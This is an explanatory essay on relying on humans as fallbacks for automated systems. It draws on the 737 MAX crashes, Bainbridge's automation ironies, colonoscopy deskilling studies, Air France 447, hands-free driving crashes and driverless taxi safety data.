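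Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the cause, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so the pilots did not get the other alarms that the fault would set off.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. On both flights the left sensor read higher than the right one, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 degrees on the second. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off around take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS began pushing the nose down after the crews retracted the flaps.

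| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unintended movement of the stabiliser | The movement came on top of a stall warning and conflicting speeds and altitudes |
| Pilots act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls by re-trimming | The Lion Air crew did so again and again, but MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and they did not fully counter the last few |
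| The response needs no exceptional skill or strength | After apparently switching off the electric trim, the Ethiopian crew still had to keep pulling on the column to stay level |
| Pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither accident crew carried it out at the first movement |

On the flight before the crash, the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, but this crew countered several movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. After landing, he told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

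The first official remedy after the Lion Air crash was a change to the manual. On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, ordered an expanded description of the runaway stabiliser procedure, which told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Judging by the flight data, the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS moved the stabiliser one last time. Boeing later developed a software update with additional layers of protection.

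The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider" how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including a review of similar assumptions for other airliners, validated methods for testing how pilots respond, and displays that make clear which action comes first. When it published them, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

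### How long does a pilot need?

The NTSB describes an assumption that pilots will act "immediately", without specifying a number of seconds. The number manufacturers have used seems to come from guidance for test flights. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), summarises the 2019 findings of an international panel of aviation authorities. The panel found that the guidance allowed test pilots one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react, and that manufacturers appeared to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

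Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, while airline pilots on routine flights expect no fault. The panel identified no studies that supported the guidance and cited several with evidence against it. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allowed, even for events they expected.

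Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner type unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on evidence such as test data. But this applies only once the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review of those assumptions. None of the proposed rules from July to mid-September 2026 on the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* page covers this subject.

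A more general duty has been in force since 26 September 2024. Under the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an aircraft must give its crew the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner", and its design must minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. This requirement doesn't specify how a manufacturer should work out how much time a crew needs. The FAA names four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them from the 2019 report. One, from 2014, did ask for manufacturers to justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA covers that in accompanying guidance.

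Industry and advisory groups have done much of the practical work. GAMA's working group found no guidance on how to check assumptions about crew behaviour, and called for a method that uses representative pilots and allows for surprise. GAMA (2024) followed with a procedure for predicting crew errors, which includes a step for defining the assumptions. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, pointed out that the FAA board that evaluates pilot training did not have to examine cases in which a manufacturer relied on the crew to intervene. In October 2024 a subcommittee of the FAA's research advisers, REDAC (2024), was still urging the agency to begin research on advanced alerting systems as soon as possible. Manufacturers' assumptions about response time are now much more open to challenge than they were before the accidents, but US rules have been slower to specify how to test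 them.

### When is a human role planned?

Aviation engineers write down what they expect of the pilot, but for many AI systems that make or recommend decisions, a company can just say there is a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* compares this to greenwashing, because the phrase makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person can do. *Humanwashing* also identifies a legal incentive. EU data protection law reserves some protections for decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company can avoid them by adding a person to the process, however little that person does.

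Adding a person also doesn't reliably improve the result. *Humanwashing* cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell when the AI was better than the people and rose when it wasn't. The studies didn't involve emergencies, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to a cockpit. The paper's critique also concerns decision systems rather than the control of physical machines, but its practical questions apply to any fallback: what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening makes a difference.

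Designers can fairly reply that nobody foresees everything. At Schiphol, the trial vehicle could drive in snow but stopped because of the snowbanks beside the road, which an ordinary driver would have passed. "Those things you can't think of", one participant said. People still had to solve the problem, but the department learned before winter operations depended on the vehicle that its snow crews would have to clear a wider strip.

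The reply is a valid excuse for missing a particular obstacle, but not for having no plan for a vehicle that stops. Any team can predict that a driverless vehicle will sometimes stop for unforeseen reasons, and can decide in advance who will come, how they will find out and how they will move the vehicle. The reply is even weaker for the 737 MAX, because Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate wrongly, and a faulty sensor was an identifiable cause.

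A planned role can therefore include surprises. It is planned if someone has chosen the person, given them the information, time and controls they need, and checked that they can do the job in realistic conditions. In its framework for automation safety, the FAA rightly starts by suggesting that designers break down a broad task such as navigation until they can define what both the automation and the pilot must do. Schiphol's 26 wheelchair attendants had a partly planned role, with training and a defined task, although the department made these arrangements late.

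Writing down the user's role is not enough. Boeing's assessment stated what the pilots would do, but Boeing had not tested whether they could recognise the failure and choose the right procedure with all the alarms going off at once.

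## Can a person do what the fallback role asks?

The realistic tests that Boeing left out would not help much if hardly anyone could do the fallback job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to create jobs like this because it removes the practice and involvement people need to take over.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that the operators of an automated plant still have two jobs: checking that the automatic controls are working, and taking over or calling someone more experienced if something goes wrong. Strauch matched her predictions to later accidents in a 2017 paper with the same title, and found about 1,800 scholarly works that cited hers. Accidents chosen because they fit a theory are weak evidence for it.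 Controlled studies are better evidence, and they support some steps of her argument more than others.

### Skill and knowledge

Bainbridge argued that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot in both directions. Someone who ran the plant by hand for years but has since been watching screens may therefore control it like a beginner. They will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

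Knowledge of how the plant behaves also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process responds by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills.

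Recent evidence on whether performance declines comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. In the second period, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

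The study compared two periods without randomly assigning patients to them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and their total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but this can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

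It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so three months seems too short for them to forget how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made them less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, the problem was more reliance on AI than lost skill.

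Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear decline in Norway. Their 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Pedersen and colleagues counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

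| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But a fallback operator normally works with the automation in place and is therefore more like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

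### Knowing what is happening now

Even an operator whose skills are intact needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand remember the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, such as which tank will fill next and what they will do about it, rather than a list of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

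Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect of being "out of the loop" with a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. People had different amounts of control over the task. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it.

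*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes a common assumption that designers should stop at a medium level of automation so that the operator stays involved. More automation is expected to steadily improve routine performance and reduce workload, while a medium level is expected to give much of this benefit and still leave people able to take over. Only a few studies had tested this idea systematically, with mixed results.

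Partial help can also add work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. Keeping someone involved is therefore worthwhile only if they have enough time and attention for the extra work.

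### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge thought that people could not reliably monitor an automated system. She relied on "vigilance" studies, going back to Norman Mackworth's work published in 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Many supervisors have more to do than watch such a display, so the limit may not apply to them, but it applies quite well to the job of waiting for a reliable machine to fail.

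Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people were better at noticing system failures when they were controlling the system than when they were monitoring automation. A person at the controls learns from each action whether the system is responding as expected.

Bainbridge's answer was to have an automatic alarm monitor the system, with a second alarm to check the first if necessary. She was sceptical of the usual ways of keeping people alert. Operators required to write down readings at regular intervals can copy the numbers without noticing what they are. Artificial computer failures would give operators more to detect, but would also teach them to distrust the computer. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a slow leak, for example, can keep the readings normal until the leak is too large to control, so the automation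 should also monitor its own corrections for unusual movements.

If people miss more failures as failures become rarer, improving the automation may not reduce accidents. The following invented figures illustrate this, assuming that every failure the driver misses leads to a crash.

| | Less reliable car | More reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failures | 10,000 km | 100,000 km |
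| Failures the driver catches | 99% | 90% |
| Failures the driver misses | 1% | 10% |
| Average distance between crashes | 10,000 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000,000 km | 100,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000,000 km |

The second car fails a tenth as often, but its driver misses ten times the share of failures, so the crash rate is the same. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have to deal with a failure about every eight months in the first car and every six or seven years in the second. They would probably be less ready for one in the second car.

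Attention may not fall by exactly this much. If drivers of the more reliable car caught 95% of its failures, it would crash half as often as the other car, and if they caught only 80%, it would crash twice as often. Once failures are more than a million kilometres apart, a car is safer than either of these even if its driver never catches one. The difficult period comes before that, when drivers have stopped expecting failures but still have to catch them.

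### Checking a machine that is better at the job

Bainbridge's remaining objection is that even perfect attention may not let the operator check the computer's decisions. Besides the problem of speed that Grote and colleagues raised, the computer may take more into account than a person and apply its criteria more precisely. The operator can then only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and human judgement is a doubtful basis for rejecting a decision it wasn't good enough to make. Bainbridge's remedy was for the computer to work by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where other methods would be technically more efficient, which gives up some of the benefit that justified using the computer.

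The objection is weaker for some tasks, because people can often recognise a bad result even when they couldn't have produced a better one. A passenger who doesn't know the fastest route across a city can still see that the car is heading for a wall. The objection is strongest for decisions whose quality becomes clear only later, such as the plant settings that operators ignored because nobody had explained how the corrections related to one another.

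*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software, face the same difficulties. Agents produce material faster than users can review it and repeatedly ask for permission to continue, until users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced developers have also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. However, designers can often make an agent wait until someone has reviewed its work, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

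### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, traces the start of the accident to ice crystals that blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds briefly disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so the two co-pilots had to take over, at night and at about 35,000 feet.

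| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Almost immediately | One co-pilot said "I have the controls" and raised the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left was correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the co-pilot at the controls kept raising the nose |
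| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended |

The aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying. The crew needed to lower the nose, but the co-pilot flying the aircraft mostly kept it raised, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning.

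The co-pilot had his hand on the controls almost at once, so by the simplest measure this was a very fast takeover. Poor vigilance doesn't explain much, because in the minutes before, the co-pilots had changed course slightly, slowed down and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. The difficulties came after the takeover, in controlling the aircraft and understanding what had happened to it.

The co-pilots had 2,936 and 6,547 flying hours, but very little relevant practice. BEA found that pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. These two had learned about stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and with advance notice. The co-pilot at the controls moved his sidestick almost from one stop to the other, which kept the aircraft rolling from side to side. This is close to what Bainbridge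 predicted for someone out of practice.

Both co-pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but they never connected it with their situation. BEA thought the exercise had been too unlike the real failure. In the simulator, the speeds disagreed without any warnings, and crews knew the scenario. On the flight, the screen showed messages in quick succession, none of which identified the speed measurements as the problem. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up.

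One accident can't show how often pilots fail in such a situation, but the BEA doubted that this crew was unusual in not reacting to the first brief stall warnings. Crews in earlier incidents with faulty speed readings had also tended to dismiss such warnings as false. Dismissing them was harmless as long as the crews kept the aircraft's speed, attitude and thrust steady.

### How much road a takeover needs

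The crew of flight 447 had perhaps a minute or two to recover. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second. If it asks the driver to take over because of a stationary obstacle, and the driver needs four seconds to respond, the time aircraft manufacturers had assumed for any pilot, the car travels about 144 metres before the driver does anything. If the driver needs ten seconds, perhaps because they were reading, it travels 361 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, then takes another 81 metres.

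The car must therefore recognise the obstacle at least 225 metres away for the faster driver and about 440 metres away for the slower one. These distances rest on assumed response times, and a driver with a hand on the wheel may still not understand the situation. A partially automated car may issue no takeover request, so the driver also has to notice the problem.

Now suppose the car recognises the obstacle at 150 metres. If it brakes by itself, it can stop with nearly 70 metres to spare, but if it hands over to the faster driver, only 6 metres are left for braking. Handing over relies on the person for the part of the task where speed matters most.

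Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever the investment needed. If engineers can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. Her example was a pressurised water nuclear reactor.

For slower failures she suggested different arrangements. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the process should shut itself down. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in the air, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. This works only if designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If there are more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should perform some of them. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, the operator has time to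 work out what is wrong.

### When takeovers go well

Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, so they have a much better chance of solving a problem when the process is slow. It also helps if they intervene often. In a plant with frequent alarms, operators get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it, which partly makes up for the unreliable equipment.

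Extra time is useful only if people can find out what is wrong. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost immediately in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch describes how the operators misread them for more than 17 hours. They thought the cause was a gap in the flow of oil inside the pipe, and twice ran the pumps to close it, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. Their supervisors accepted this explanation. The operators realised their mistake when a company employee at the site told them what had happened. More time at the same screens would not necessarily have helped, because the operators already had an explanation that seemed to fit the alarms.

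Warnings work better when they point to a particular fault. In an FAA experiment with a simulated drone control station, sound improved pilots' responses to engine failures but not to heading-control failures. This may be because a change in engine noise directs attention to the engine, while a drone that turns the wrong way may sound normal.

Rail systems offer a more developed example. *Automated Railway*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), describes a standard cab display that shows the train's speed against the target speed and the braking curve ahead, so the driver can see a speed restriction coming and prepare for it. If the train goes too fast, the driver gets a visual and audible warning, and if that isn't enough, the train brakes automatically. A person can therefore do the job well most of the time, and is not the only protection when they don't.

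Driverless metros need a different arrangement because their supervisors sit in a control centre. The supervisors have camera views that a driver wouldn't have, but they can't hear or feel the train. In Nuremberg, former drivers have retrained as service staff who work in the stations and can quickly reach a train with a problem. ERA presents these as examples of good practice and gives no measurements of how well the staff take over.

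Operators also need recent practice, and Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators at one automated plant she knew of already did this without permission, switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Where hands-on control is impractical, operators need a simulator, which must be realistic if they have to learn fast, accurate reactions.

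Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge wanted operators to prepare for these by practising general strategies for solving problems with the information they have, since written procedures can't cover everything. Flight 447 suggests that trainers should sometimes introduce even familiar faults without warning, with the false leads and competing alarms of a real failure. The cost of this training may not fall as the equipment improves. Bainbridge expected that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

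## What happened on the roads when drivers were the fallback?

Bainbridge wrote mostly about trained operators in control rooms. Anyone who buys a car with automatic steering may now have to supervise it at motorway speed, usually with no training. What the driver has to do depends on the car's level of driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 defined by the engineering organisation SAE International. Shneiderman criticised this scale for treating automation and human control as opposites, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses it.

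At Levels 0 and 1 the person drives, helped at most with either steering or speed. From Level 2 upwards, the levels differ mainly in who has to act when the automation reaches its limits.

| Level | What the car does | What the person at the wheel must do | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout, and step in without being asked | The driver, at every moment |
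| 3 (conditional) | Does all the driving in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam | Stay awake and take over when the car requests it | The driver, after a request |
| 4 (high) | Does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions | Nothing, and the seat can be empty | The car, which must reach a safe stop by itself |
| 5 (full) | Does all the driving anywhere | Nothing | The car |

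The levels describe who has which duty, and a car's level is a poor guide to how well it drives. A Level 2 car may need no help for hours, but its driver has the same duty throughout, even when driving hands-free.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved, but they must keep their eyes on the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes, eight days apart, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at night. Three people died. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

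At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the first car, a Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped ahead in the same lane. The Honda's driver, who died, probably had a blood alcohol level almost four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

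The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 4 seconds in total and at the road for 1, in three glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The monitoring system classed him as attentive because it gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count.

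At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the second car, a Ford, was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota. The drivers of the two stopped cars died, one while standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

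The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The monitoring system recorded her looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. But the one photograph it took shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him looking through the windscreen.

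She had less time than the driver in San Antonio. At her speed the stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. Another car had just swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers, and it may have blocked her view for part of that time.

### A hazard left to the driver

According to the technical findings, so much depended on these two people because of a limit in BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which slows the car behind slower traffic. Ford designed it not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous on a motorway.

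Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the sensors detect a hazard with high certainty. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty at night and at such speeds. In Philadelphia the car's software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

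This is a defensible compromise if the driver is watching the road. But it makes the driver the only dependable protection against a stopped car, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver whose car had slowed behind traffic hundreds of times could easily assume it would also slow for a stationary vehicle. In this respect, Ford came close to relying on Trentesaux and Millot's magic human.

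Even late braking by the car could have made a large difference. The NTSB gave an example based on a US emergency-braking standard that most new cars must meet from September 2029. A car travelling at 74 mph that brakes hard 146 feet (45 metres) from an obstacle still hits it, but at about 39 mph. One study of crash data estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

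The NTSB also criticised several settings that Ford allowed:

- Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had done so.
- Drivers could use BlueCruise without the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit. The Philadelphia driver's speed suggests that it was off.
- Even with that feature on, drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so it could have gone through the roadworks at 65 mph.
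- Hands-free driving remained available in roadworks with a reduced speed limit.

The hands-on version of BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph. The NTSB called this limit "clearly excessive", although it played no part in these crashes. The NTSB did praise Ford for restricting hands-free driving to approved roads and for monitoring drivers' eyes as well as their steering.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from over-reliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it included misuse and impairment in the probable cause, and listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

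Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. It also said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, reports that Ford had earlier told NHTSA that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Both statements can be true without answering the NTSB's criticism, which concerns what Ford designed the system to do and what it left to the driver, rather than whether any parts failed.

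### What Ford's own tests had found

For years Ford had said that partial automation was too much of a challenge, because drivers had to stay attentive and some would become complacent. It turned to driver assistance in the late 2010s, when fully self-driving cars were proving difficult and expensive. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, which draws on unredacted company documents from 2018 and 2019.

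In June 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driving system, on a motorway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed the system would return the car to its lane if the automatic steering failed and the car drifted out. Most drivers (80%) missed the first warning to take over, a flashing green light, but noticed later warnings.

Ford tested its own system in California in 2019. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct cruise control button, and 60% had the same false belief about drifting out of the lane. When Ford staged an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

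Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one session. It also says that neither customer feedback nor its own research since the launch has shown that drivers find the system confusing. General Motors says the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology. These are fair points about people trying a system for the first time, but they are less reassuring about experienced users. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked, but he seems to have trusted it too much on a quiet, straight road.

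Better instructions can correct a false belief about lane-keeping, but they probably do much less about complacency, since every uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to relax. In a survey that the NTSB cites, owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and thought it safer to do them then than when driving manually. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. That variation suggests that over-reliance depends partly on design and marketing, not only on the driver.

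### A professional behind the wheel

Employing someone to watch the system does not solve the problem either. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless system and paid an operator to sit at the wheel and take over when necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the operator had been looking at her phone. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

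Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The operator was therefore the fallback for an immature system, and had fewer safeguards than an ordinary buyer of the same Volvo. The NTSB blamed her inattention, as well as Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with their complacency.

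### Tesla under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, despite its name, and the driver must watch the road. NHTSA is examining two weaknesses in it.

One investigation concerns driving in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining whether the software recognises when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded the camera image, and whether it warns the driver properly. If the software doesn't detect that the image is poor, it can't warn the driver, who as the fallback has to notice the problem unaided.

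The other weakness is breaking traffic laws. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas over reports that they had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the initial total as 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver who expects the car to stop may not realise until it is already at the line that it isn't going to.

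NHTSA also investigates individual crashes, and since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Teslas that may have been using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It can be difficult to establish whether the system was on. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends reported the crash. If his account is correct, both the driver and the driver monitoring failed; otherwise, the crash may have little to do with automation.

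### Cars that ask the driver to take over

At Level 3, drivers do not have to watch the road all the time. In California and Nevada, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first such system on sale in the US, worked only on suitable motorways, in heavy traffic and at up to 40 mph. The driver could watch a film but had about ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver did not respond, the car braked to a stop in its lane.

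Drive Pilot therefore still used the driver as the fallback, but did not rely on the driver alone. Its low speed also made stopping a reasonable last resort more often than it would be at 75 mph. But few customers bought it, and in January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Ford's chief executive still sees potential in an "eyes-off" system, according to the Wall Street Journal. Level 3 cars have been too few, and their use too restricted, to produce a crash record that can be compared with those of Levels 2 and 4.

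### Taking the driver out

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies must report even small incidents involving driverless cars to the federal government, but people often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of incidents involving Level 4 vehicles. They then compared the number of such crashes per mile in Waymo's driverless operation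 with police-reported crashes per mile among human drivers in the same areas and years.

| | Human drivers | Driverless Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 100 | 32 |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 100 | 9 |
| Being hit from behind | 100 | 60 |

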